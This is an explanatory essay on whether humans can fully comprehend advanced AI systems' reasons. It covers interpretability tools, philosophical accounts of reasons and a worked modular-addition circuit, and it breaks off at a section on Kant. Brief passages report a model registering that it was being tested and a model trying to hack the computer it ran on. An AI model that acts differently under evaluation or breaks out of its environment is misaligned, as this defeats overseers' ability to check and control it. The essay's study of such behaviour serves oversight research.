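# Whether humans can fully comprehend the internal reasons of advanced AI systems

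## What researchers can read inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of them. Anyone who has the file containing these numbers can read every one, copy the model exactly, or change a single number and run the same question again to see what difference it makes. No biologist has that kind of access to a living brain. Even with this access, nobody, including the companies that make the models, can fully explain why a large model gives one answer rather than another.

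Better tools and more work may be enough to close that gap, or something about human minds or explanation itself may prevent people from ever finding the full answer. Judging the arguments for each view requires some idea of what is in the file and what happens when the model runs.

### From text to a next word

A language model repeats one small operation. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The first step replaces each token with a long list of numbers, which at this stage encodes little beyond which token it is. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a component that engineers call attention moves information between positions, so that the list at "is" can pick up something from the list at "Dallas". A second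 component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Each component adds its result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step like this:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the lists after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the lists after that layer's attention has added its part but before the MLP has. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "Austin" has the highest probability. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

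A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine what the network computes. They stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, including the lists described above. Every component adds to these lists, so the final list is a sum of contributions that researchers can examine separately. This is one reason Barez and colleagues consider this design, the transformer, well suited to analysis.

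A model's weights are set by training, not written by hand. Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers, how long the lists), the training text, a measure of error and a rule for reducing it. The weights start out random. The training program compares the model's prediction for a stretch of real text with the token that came next, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of repetitions the model predicts well, and further rounds of training turn it into an assistant. The engineers therefore design a procedure. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software: a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that in. No programmer put "Austin"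 into the model, and Amodei describes this kind of difference with a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, that models are "grown more than they are built".

### Five notions, with small examples

Researchers have looked for meaning in single neurons, each of which is one entry in a list of activations. This sometimes worked in image models, where they found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated things, and combinations of neurons seem to carry the meaning instead. A September 2026 guide to tools for looking inside models, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

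A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that tracks some property and that later computation may use. In the toy network, "1 and 2 together" is the cat feature. Coding by combination would let a network represent far more properties than it has neurons, an idea researchers call superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They also reserve the word "feature" for patterns that match a concept humans can interpret. That usage is awkward here because it settles by definition whether humans could interpret all the patterns a network relies on, which should remain an open question.

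A **probe** is a simple test for whether the activations carry a given property. Suppose a network has three neurons, and their average activations over many texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). These averages serve as the cat direction. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching average and adds the results. Activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) score about 0.83, so the text is probably about cats, while activations of (0, 0.9, 0.1) score about 0.04, so it probably isn't. Probes on real models work the same way, with thousands of numbers and a little more statistics. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built a probe to check whether its model Claude Mythos Preview registered that it was in a test, and found that it did 8 to 17 percent of the time.

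Probes are limited because researchers have to choose the property in advance. A high score also shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

An **intervention** deals with the second weakness. A researcher deliberately changes activations or weights to see how the output changes. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A pattern for France appeared in the activations, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word "France". When they swapped it for the pattern for China, the model answered with the yuan. This is much better evidence than a correlation would be that the pattern for France helped produce the original answer.

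Interventions can also steer a model, but successful steering is weaker evidence that researchers understand it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that gives in too easily when a patient dismisses good advice. Researchers can record its activations on texts that show someone holding firm and on texts that show someone giving in, average the difference, and add the resulting vector to its activations at every step. This often helps, but it also often stops helping on slightly different tasks, which suggests that the researchers found a way to change the behavior without learning what the vector does inside the model.

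What if nobody knows which properties to look for? A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller network that proposes candidates. It takes a list of activations h and rewrites it as a much longer list z that is almost entirely zeros, in such a way that a fixed dictionary of patterns D can rebuild the original, so that h ≈ Dz. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the toy network, the dictionary would hold cat (1, 1, 0), chair (1, 0, 1) and bread (0, 1, 1). Activations of (2, 1, 1) have no obvious meaning until the autoencoder splits them into one part cat and one part chair. Anthropic used this method to extract over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and Amodei believed these were a small fraction of the features in the model.

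A person or another AI system labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The label can mislead because it may describe the feature's topic accurately without describing its role in the model's computation. When Mythos tried to hack the computer it was running on, Anthropic found that features it had labelled as security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been feeding into computations that restrained it.

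A **circuit** is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable step of its computation. For the question about Dallas, Amodei describes a circuit in which the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together then trigger "Austin". The model identifies the state first, as a person might, rather than looking up a stored pairing of Dallas with Austin. Of the five notions, a circuit comes closest to what people ordinarily want from an explanation because it gives steps in order.

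### A formal object studied by experiment

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science". Physicists and biologists study nature by observation and experiment, and look for mathematics that fits. Algebraists study abstract objects by proof. Interpretability researchers study an abstract object by experiment, even though it is a function that someone could in principle write out in full before the first experiment.

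Deriving a model's output from its complete formula doesn't explain why the model produced it. The formula gives the output for any input, to any precision, but so does running the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical or numerical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, but they don't know the algorithm and often don't know the goal. To recover these, they have to posit variables that nobody observes directly, chiefly features, much as physicists posited particles. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a textbook-style treatment of deep learning, calls this approach "empirical mathematics". Researchers guess which variables a model uses internally, work out what should happen if the guess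 is right, and check by changing something inside the model.

Interpretability researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and reach any part of the system. Unlike neuroscientists, they therefore can't blame poor instruments when they fail to explain a decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom at will and still did not understand the weather. Since the researchers aren't missing data about the network, the obstacle must lie in how the network is described or in people's ability to grasp that description.

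### How far the methods reach in 2026

The newest tool for reading a model's internals is the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It takes an activation at a middle layer and ranks words by how much a small push in that direction would raise the model's chance of producing them, now or later, on average over a thousand varied texts. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted, but the lens turned up "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" along the way. On other inputs, it showed the model registering a bug in a piece of code or a hidden malicious instruction in search results. The researchers report that the lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and that its output is mostly noise in roughly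 the first third of the layers.

Sparse autoencoders have worked less well than people hoped in 2023. One problem is that a researcher who reads features off an autoencoder is reading a second network that approximates the model being studied. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these readings are on five small open models. They searched for rewordings of a sentence that would change the reading, and compared the twenty strongest features before and after. In one case, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for pathogens, while a near-synonymous version activated features for workplace culture. When a single word was swapped for a synonym, the autoencoder for GPT-2, a model from 2019, kept on average about 11 of its top 20 features (calculated from the paper's overlap score), and the one for Gemma 2 2B, a newer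 Google model, kept 17 or 18. After a full paraphrase, they kept about 5 and 14. This instability is a problem for anyone who wants to screen requests by feature. It is less clearly a fault of the autoencoders, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21 percent of the one-word swaps, so some of the instability was in the model and a faithful reading should have reflected it.

Circuits give the most convincing results, though only on narrow problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks (2026)* cites two as the strongest evidence in the field: induction heads, which are pairs of attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and the circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence received something. But most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, as Barez and colleagues note, rather than a plan that unfolds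 over thousands of tokens. Training the stand-in networks for circuit tracing can also take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and the leading models are far larger. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the tools help "around the edges" and that nobody should rely on them as a solution, which seems about right for 2026.

### The question in two forms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi name two conjectures about how far humans can comprehend advanced AI systems, but do not argue for either. Strong Explanatory Optimism is the view that humans can comprehend everything that matters to such a system's behaviour, and Weak Explanatory Optimism is the view that they can comprehend most of it.

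"Can" here allows people as much time as they need, along with notes, software and the best explanations anyone could devise. "Everything that matters" leaves out numerical noise. Even with these allowances, a single consideration that shapes what a system does and that no human could grasp would refute the strong claim. The weak claim would survive such a case, but it needs a measure of "most", and researchers have not agreed on one. "Most" could refer to the variation in the activations or to the behaviour, which are different quantities, and a person could comprehend nearly all of a system by either measure and still miss the one rare thing that mattered.

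Both forms of the question are about what humans could understand, but nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about what researchers have managed to explain so far. Barez and colleagues describe the incompleteness, poor scaling and unreliable control they document as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That is a judgement about where research is heading, and they allow elsewhere in their survey that translating a distributed network into terms a human can follow may be inherently lossy, with no good way to tell how much is lost. The mood of the field is no guide either, since it went from elation in 2023 to gloom by 2025 and has partly recovered since. To show that humans cannot comprehend a system, someone has to identify an obstacle that would remain however good the tools became.

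Several obstacles might keep humans from fully comprehending a model's reasons. Immanuel Kant held that people know things only as they appear to beings with human senses and concepts, so every explanation of a model might describe how it appears to humans and not what it is in itself. Arthur Schopenhauer argued that causal explanation describes how one state follows another but leaves out the inner nature of what is acting. A model that could state its own reasons might offer a way around both limits, provided that its statements matched its computation. A model might also use concepts that no human could understand, however well someone explained them. A correct explanation might have too many steps for a person to follow, even if each step were clear. And several incompatible explanations might fit every possible observation of a network and every possible experiment on it, so that no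 evidence could show which of them gives its reasons.

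## What counts as a reason and as full comprehension

The question "Why did the AI system give that answer?" can mean several things. In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book that applies the philosophy of language to AI, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie who applies online for a mortgage. The bank turns her down within minutes because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550.

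The bank tries to explain by showing Lucie a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. It also shows her the list of roughly 100,000 integers that encodes her finances, personal details and social media activity, and lets her watch the numbers pass from layer to layer until 550 comes out at the end. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle that has just produced the number 13,483 and asks what this has to do with her creditworthiness. Nobody at the bank knows, or can tell her whether the problem was her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the French film fans she follows on Twitter.

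### Cause, consideration and justification

Everything the bank showed Lucie belongs to the **cause** of her score, meaning the numbers and operations that produced it. This account is complete, but it doesn't help her. She wants to know the **consideration** that SmartCredit acted on, such as the late payments. She may also want a **justification**, a fact that makes 550 a fair score, whether or not it played any part in producing the score. Suppose Lucie has large debts that she will never repay, but SmartCredit lowered her score because of her address and didn't take the debts into account. The debts would justify the refusal, but the consideration SmartCredit acted on was her address, which doesn't justify it.

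Philosophers make similar distinctions about people's reasons. Cappelen and Dever borrow an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal is John's motivating reason, the thing he acts on. John's knowledge of the betrayal also explains the punch, but it isn't what he acts on. It is a separate question whether betrayal is a good reason, which philosophers call a normative reason, to punch someone. Schopenhauer distinguished four kinds of reason.

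An internal reason is whatever inside a system makes it give one output rather than another, described as a consideration the system acts on and not only as a numerical cause. A justification can be useful, but it can't substitute for the internal reason. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on AI systems that do not lie, notes that if a system backed up its claims with evidence and reasoning, this could help people evaluate the claims even if the reasoning did not reflect how the system reached them. If SmartCredit printed a sound argument for refusing Lucie, a bank manager could rely on it when deciding whether to lend, but a regulator couldn't rely on it to find out whether SmartCredit marks people down for their address.

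### Where in the system a reason would be

Marr's three levels (goal, algorithm and implementation) show what kind of description Lucie needs. The bank would say that SmartCredit's goal is to measure creditworthiness. But SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given, so strictly speaking its goal is to imitate those assessors, including their prejudices. A description of its algorithm would list the properties of an applicant that the network tracks and the steps that lead from them to a score.

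Lucie has seen the full implementation and heard a little about the goal. She is asking about the algorithm, and her question might have no answer. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) points out that it could be entirely misleading to talk about what a language model represents. Researchers could then explain the model's behavior without representations, either as movements of points in a high-dimensional space or as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Harding finds it more plausible that current models do have internal representations. If they had none, they would have no internal reasons, and failing to find any would not be evidence about the limits of human minds.

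The claim that SmartCredit marked Lucie down for late payments implies that something inside it represented late payments. Harding gives the example of a language model that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. Testing this requires an account of what it means for a model to represent a word as a verb, and Harding offers three conditions.

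The activations must carry information about the property, which a researcher can check with a probe. If a probe on SmartCredit's sixth layer can distinguish late payers from punctual ones, that layer carries information about late payment.

**Use.** The system must use that information to do its task. A researcher can check this by removing the information from the activations, disturbing as little else as possible, and seeing whether the system's scores get worse. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes between a property becoming readable in the activations and later computation using it.

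**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activations to represent the property incorrectly. To test this, a researcher could take the pattern that late payers produce, insert it while SmartCredit scores someone who has always paid on time, and see whether the score falls as it would for a late payer.

The possibility of error is required because it separates representing something from merely carrying information about it, which many things do. Smoke carries information about fire, to use an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), but it can't misrepresent fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a sense that rules out error, since a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. A representation can be wrong, but it can be hard to say when it is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a state that normally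 responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light. This could be described as mistaking the horse for a dog, or as correctly detecting a dog-or-dimly-lit-horse. The paper's answer, which follows a tradition in the philosophy of biology, is that a state's content depends partly on what the system is set up to do with it, and that either learning or evolution can set a system up. If SmartCredit's late-payment pattern also appears for people who have recently moved house, and the later layers treat them the same way as late payers, then the pattern is wrong about the people who moved.

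Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation does not explain anything on its own and so has no place in a test for representation. It also objects that Harding ties her conditions to a particular task, which makes any finding less general. For example, a pattern that represents late payment when SmartCredit scores mortgages would have to be tested again when it scores car loans. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for beliefs and proposes instead that they be accurate, used, coherent with one another and uniform across subjects. Harding offers her conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

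For internal reasons, what matters most is whether the system uses a property, since it can't have acted on one that its later layers don't use. But error matters to Lucie. If SmartCredit represented her as a late payer when she had paid on time, she has a complaint, and listing which patterns were active wouldn't express it.

A related method, presented in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), computes how strongly each neuron supports a proposition. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for instance, one neuron supports the proposition "the image shows a 3" with strength 2.36. A similar figure for the neuron that produced 13,483 would be the kind of answer Lucie asked for. The method computes these strengths by running the network forward, so a researcher would still need to intervene on that neuron to find out how much it contributed to the 550.

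### Chalmers: look for beliefs and goals

A pattern that met all of Harding's conditions would show Lucie that late payments mattered, but not what SmartCredit represented about them. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to identify whole propositions, not just concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. In an example from Chalmers that fits SmartCredit well, a system might believe that a certain demographic group is often denied loans, or it might have this as a goal.

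Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second system takes in the computational facts about an AI system and prints its attitudes as they change. His example log, for a chess move, records the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for Lucie might record a judgment that she has paid late four times, a judgment that assessors score such people below 600, and the output 550. Chalmers would like the log to include reasons as well, as links from each attitude to any later ones it played a substantial role in forming. Those links are very close to internal reasons in the sense used here.

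Researchers can already read some propositions from a network's internal states. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to find that its activations recorded which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the record of a tile from black to white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Jiahai Feng and colleagues read statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" by finding how a network binds a name to a country. Both results concern states that resemble beliefs and come from small artificial worlds in which the researchers knew all the facts. Chalmers knows of no comparable way to read goals. The results can also be brittle. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edit held for sentences that began with the tower but not for one that began "Rome has a tower called".

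Chalmers names two limits that better tools would not remove. The first is that a system that believes some proposition arguably also believes "that proposition or any other", which gives it endlessly many beliefs, too many for any log. He would restrict the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones. For full comprehension, "all the reasons" then has to mean all the reasons above some threshold. The second limit is the halting problem, which is that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a system's attitudes depended on that, some of them could be missing from any log. This limit concerns only systems that run in open-ended loops, so it does not apply to SmartCredit, which has ten layers and always finishes.

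SmartCredit may not even have attitudes to log. Training pushed it toward agreement with human assessors, but it could agree with them perfectly without an internal state representing this aim. Chalmers responds to this kind of worry by defining attitudes more broadly. A thermostat has no desires in the ordinary sense, but it represents the temperature and aims at 70 degrees, and he would count these as attitudes in a generalized sense. This avoids an argument about whether machines have minds. It also means that an entry headed "goal" might describe how the whole system behaves, with no single place in the network where the goal could be changed.

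### Cappelen and Dever: no need to look inside

Cappelen and Dever distrust attempts to find an AI system's reasons by looking inside it. They argue that reasons have content, so a reason for refusing Lucie has to be about something, such as her payments. The content of a state depends on factors outside the system, such as its training history, its causal links to the world and the part it plays in people's lives. Humans have also always explained their own and one another's actions without knowing anything about the brain's computational structure. Cappelen and Dever conclude that giving reasons doesn't require knowledge of internal structure. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to go further and call that knowledge irrelevant, in which case researchers who look for reasons inside a network are making a mistake.

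The historical premise is true, but it shows only that people can manage without knowledge of the internals, not that the internals are irrelevant. People treated fevers for centuries without knowing that bacteria caused many of them.

The comparison with people also depends on a lot of shared background. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) gives two ordinary explanations that satisfy everyone: an employee was late because the bus was cancelled and she had to walk, and a child ate his brother's dessert because his brother had stolen a sausage from him. These work because the listener already knows what employees and small boys are like. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could expect an equally satisfactory explanation of every prediction made by a network as complex as a brain. Cappelen and Dever themselves describe AI systems as more alien than the aliens of science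 fiction. If that's right, how well explanation works among humans is a poor guide to how well it will work on SmartCredit. An explanation that satisfies everyone can also be false, as the first one would be if the employee had in fact overslept.

Cappelen and Dever's own discussion of a stop sign detector provides a harder test. Someone trains a network on photographs until a light blinks for stop signs. The network may be responding to some complicated structural property of the photographs that happened to accompany stop signs in training, and a few bits of colored tape on a sign can reveal the difference. They add that two networks trained on the same photographs can end up detecting quite different properties. Similarly, two copies of SmartCredit might have the same training data and the same role in the same bank, and both give Lucie 550, one because of her late payments and the other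 because of her address. Their reasons would then differ even though everything outside the two systems is the same.

A defender could rightly reply that, in simple cases, the bank can tell the two copies apart without examining the network's internals. It could change only Lucie's address in the input and see which copy raises her score. With 100,000 inputs, though, the bank can try only a tiny share of the combinations, and a network might react to an address only in combinations that nobody thinks to try. Examining the internals can suggest which combinations to try.

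Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate what a state means from whether it caused the output. A pattern in SmartCredit may mean "late payment" partly because of where its inputs come from and how the programmers trained it, as Cappelen and Dever hold. Whether that pattern lowered Lucie's score depends on what happened in the network on the day she applied. Chalmers can accept this, since he allows interpretation to draw on facts about the environment. Cappelen and Dever concede that their theory does not reveal any internal reasoning that might have produced Lucie's score. An internal reason needs both a content and a causal role, and only investigating the network, from within or by experimenting on its inputs, can establish the causal role.

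### Four things that might count as comprehension

A researcher who can predict SmartCredit's scores does not necessarily comprehend it, because anyone with a second copy of SmartCredit can predict them perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this kind of prediction to an oracle's prophecy, which people can trust only because of the oracle's record.

She might mean that she can **compress** its behavior into something shorter, which is closer to understanding. A table of a pendulum's positions goes on forever, but an equation and a starting position let anyone regenerate it because they capture a regularity in the motion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compression alone isn't enough either, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

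Or she might have an account that is **faithful**. Researchers often use this word for an account that gives the same outputs as the model, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioral faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also depends on how closely the account's intermediate activations at each layer match the model's over some range of inputs. Suppose SmartCredit scores people by address, and late payers mostly live in the same few streets. A rule about late payments could then reproduce nearly every score, so it would have high behavioral faithfulness, but it would be wrong about SmartCredit's reasons.

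An account can be faithful at every step and still be too long, at a million pages, for a person to **grasp**. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the view from the philosophy of science that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. A person shows that she grasps an explanation when she can use it to say what would have happened to Lucie with two fewer late payments, predict the effect of removing a part of the network, and notice when a new kind of applicant falls outside the explanation.

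A person fully comprehends an AI system when they grasp all the internal reasons that matter to its behavior, correctly at each step, and can use that understanding on new cases. This requires both explanatory faithfulness and grasp. Successful prediction is evidence of full comprehension, and some compression is unavoidable because human memory is small. People will set different thresholds for which reasons matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A bank that wants to know roughly what SmartCredit rewards can use a less detailed account than a court that wants to know why SmartCredit refused one person.

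### A network that adds on a dial

Nobody has comprehended a large language model to this standard, but researchers have made a claim that comes close for much smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and wrote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm the networks learned. Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112, so 70 + 60, which is normally 130, wraps around to 17.

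The main network Nanda and colleagues studied has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It takes two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers c. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these but failed on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. To get unseen sums right, the network must have learned some method, and Nanda and colleagues set out to identify it.

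The method is to turn numbers into angles. Imagine a dial with 113 marks and a pointer that moves 14 marks for every unit. The number 1 puts the pointer on mark 14, the number 2 on mark 28, and so on round the dial. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. It uses several such dials at once, each with its own step size k, and one unit on a dial turns the pointer through the angle

w = 2πk / 113

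The network's first set of weights converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of the pointer, and does the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates to get the pointer's position for the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally the network compares this position with the position of every possible answer c, which it can do with one more identity:

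cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This last formula suits a neural network because it separates the question, a+b, from the candidate answer, c. The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the network can store them in its output weights.

The result is largest when c is the right answer, because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, including zero. If c is correct, a+b−c is 0 or 113, so the angle w(a+b−c) is 0 or 2πk, which is k full turns. If c is wrong, a+b−c is not a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime, multiplying by k can't make it one, so the angle is never a whole number of turns and the cosine is less than 1.

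Take 70 + 60 on the dial with k = 14. The number 70 moves the pointer 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks over. The number 60 takes it to mark 49. The coordinates, rounded, are cos(wa) = −0.468 and sin(wa) = −0.884 for 70, and cos(wb) = −0.914 and sin(wb) = 0.405 for 60. The identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.786

and, in the same way, sin(w(a+b)) ≈ 0.619. This is mark 12, as it should be, since 76 + 49 = 125 and 125 − 113 = 12. The candidate answer 17 also lands on mark 12, because 14 × 17 = 238 and 238 − 226 = 12. Its coordinates are the same, and the last identity gives 0.786² + 0.619², which is 1 apart from rounding.

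One dial would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only very slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. The answer 9, for example, lands on mark 13, beside the correct mark, and scores 0.998. The main network uses five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. An answer that is nearly right on one dial is usually far off on another. The table shows the scores for the correct answer, 17, for 9, and for the next number, 18. It gives every dial equal weight, which the real network does only roughly.

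| Dial (k) | c = 17 | c = 9 | c = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.712 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | −0.367 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | −0.651 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.692 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.969 |
| Total | 5.000 | 1.395 | −1.967 |

On these dials, 18 is a much weaker competitor to 17 than 9 is, though a person might expect it to be a close one because it comes right after 17. Someone who has followed the algorithm can see why, and could work out the strongest competitor for any other sum.

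### How the researchers checked it

A network could get every sum right by another method, so correct answers alone couldn't confirm this explanation. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the sines and cosines inside the network. The output weights consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of under 0.55 percent. Multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in the MLP's activations along the ten matching directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

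They then intervened, mostly by ablation, which means removing a part of the network or replacing it with something simpler. They measured the damage by the loss, which is near zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right answer. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024.

Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores hurt performance significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 percent. In the most telling test, keeping only the ten directions in the MLP halved the loss, while removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (about 4.73).

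These results meet Harding's conditions for information and use about as clearly as any in the field. For misrepresentation, the account predicts that if a researcher turned all five pointers forward by the angle for one unit while the network was adding 70 and 60, the network would answer 18 instead of 17.

### Whether this is full comprehension

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, describes the algorithm as "completely understandable". According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which discusses the same work, fully comprehending how transformers do modular addition "remains challenging", particularly in theory. Both can be right, because people can easily understand an algorithm without completely understanding the network that runs it.

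A person can grasp the algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sums it up in one phrase, saying that the network represents numbers as rotations and composes them. The explanation also carries over to new cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the same analysis to a very different kind of network, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, and found that it uses the same trigonometric identities. Finally, the steps of the explanation match steps in the network, which is not true of most explanations of AI systems. When asked how it adds, for instance, a language model may describe the method taught in school even though it used another.

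The match isn't exact. The researchers found no comparably good formula for 79 of the 512 neurons, and the sum of cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the output scores. Removing the unexplained remainder improved the network, so the explanation describes a slightly better network than the real one. This hardly matters for addition, because the remainder doesn't change the answers, but an unexplained 5 percent of the variation in SmartCredit's scores could be the whole reason it refused Lucie.

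The formulas for the neurons are also fitted to what each neuron does, which they approximate well, rather than derived from the weights. The algorithm also doesn't explain why this network learned those five step sizes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks, and that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. A person who comprehends one trained network therefore may not comprehend another that does the same task, and small networks can also be interpreted in competing ways.

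Nanda and colleagues explained much of how the algorithm arose. By tracking the key frequencies through training, they found that the network spent its first 1,400 passes memorizing, built the dials between about 1,400 and 9,400, and then shed what it had memorized. Its accuracy on new sums jumped suddenly during this last stage, as a result of these gradual changes. But how the algorithm arose is a different question from why the network gives 17 as the sum of 70 and 60.

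This explanation amounts to full comprehension, or very close to it, if it only has to account for whether the network gets its sums right, but not if it has to account for every digit of every score. The result modestly supports optimism, because it shows that training can produce a method that no one programmed and that people can then recover step by step.

The point is modest because the task made the analysis easier. The researchers knew the right answer to all 12,769 possible questions and could test every one. They could also draw on the theory of sines, cosines and frequencies, which mathematicians had worked out long before. The network did a single thing with a single circuit, and the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. Because the network only added two numbers and had no beliefs about the world or competing goals, the case is weak evidence about whether Chalmers's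 log is possible.

Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and for some time their method seemed to use every frequency at once, in no pattern that people could follow. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that it looked this way because researchers had been analyzing multiplication with frequencies that suit addition. When the analysis used frequencies that suit multiplication, only a few remained. The network converts each number to a kind of logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition, and then adds on dials as before. People could understand the same weights once they applied a concept that mathematicians already had.

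## Kant on appearances and things in themselves

The network that multiplies seemed to follow no pattern until researchers analyzed it with different frequencies, so what they saw depended partly on the concepts they used. Immanuel Kant made a much more general claim of this kind in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). He argued that people know things only as they appear to beings with human senses and concepts, and never as they are in themselves. If that is true, even a perfect explanation of a neural network describes the network as it appears to people. Kant's account of appearances gives little support to the further conclusion that the network's real reasons must lie somewhere behind the explanation, though some narrower arguments in his spirit support it more strongly.

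### Why Kant held that people know only appearances

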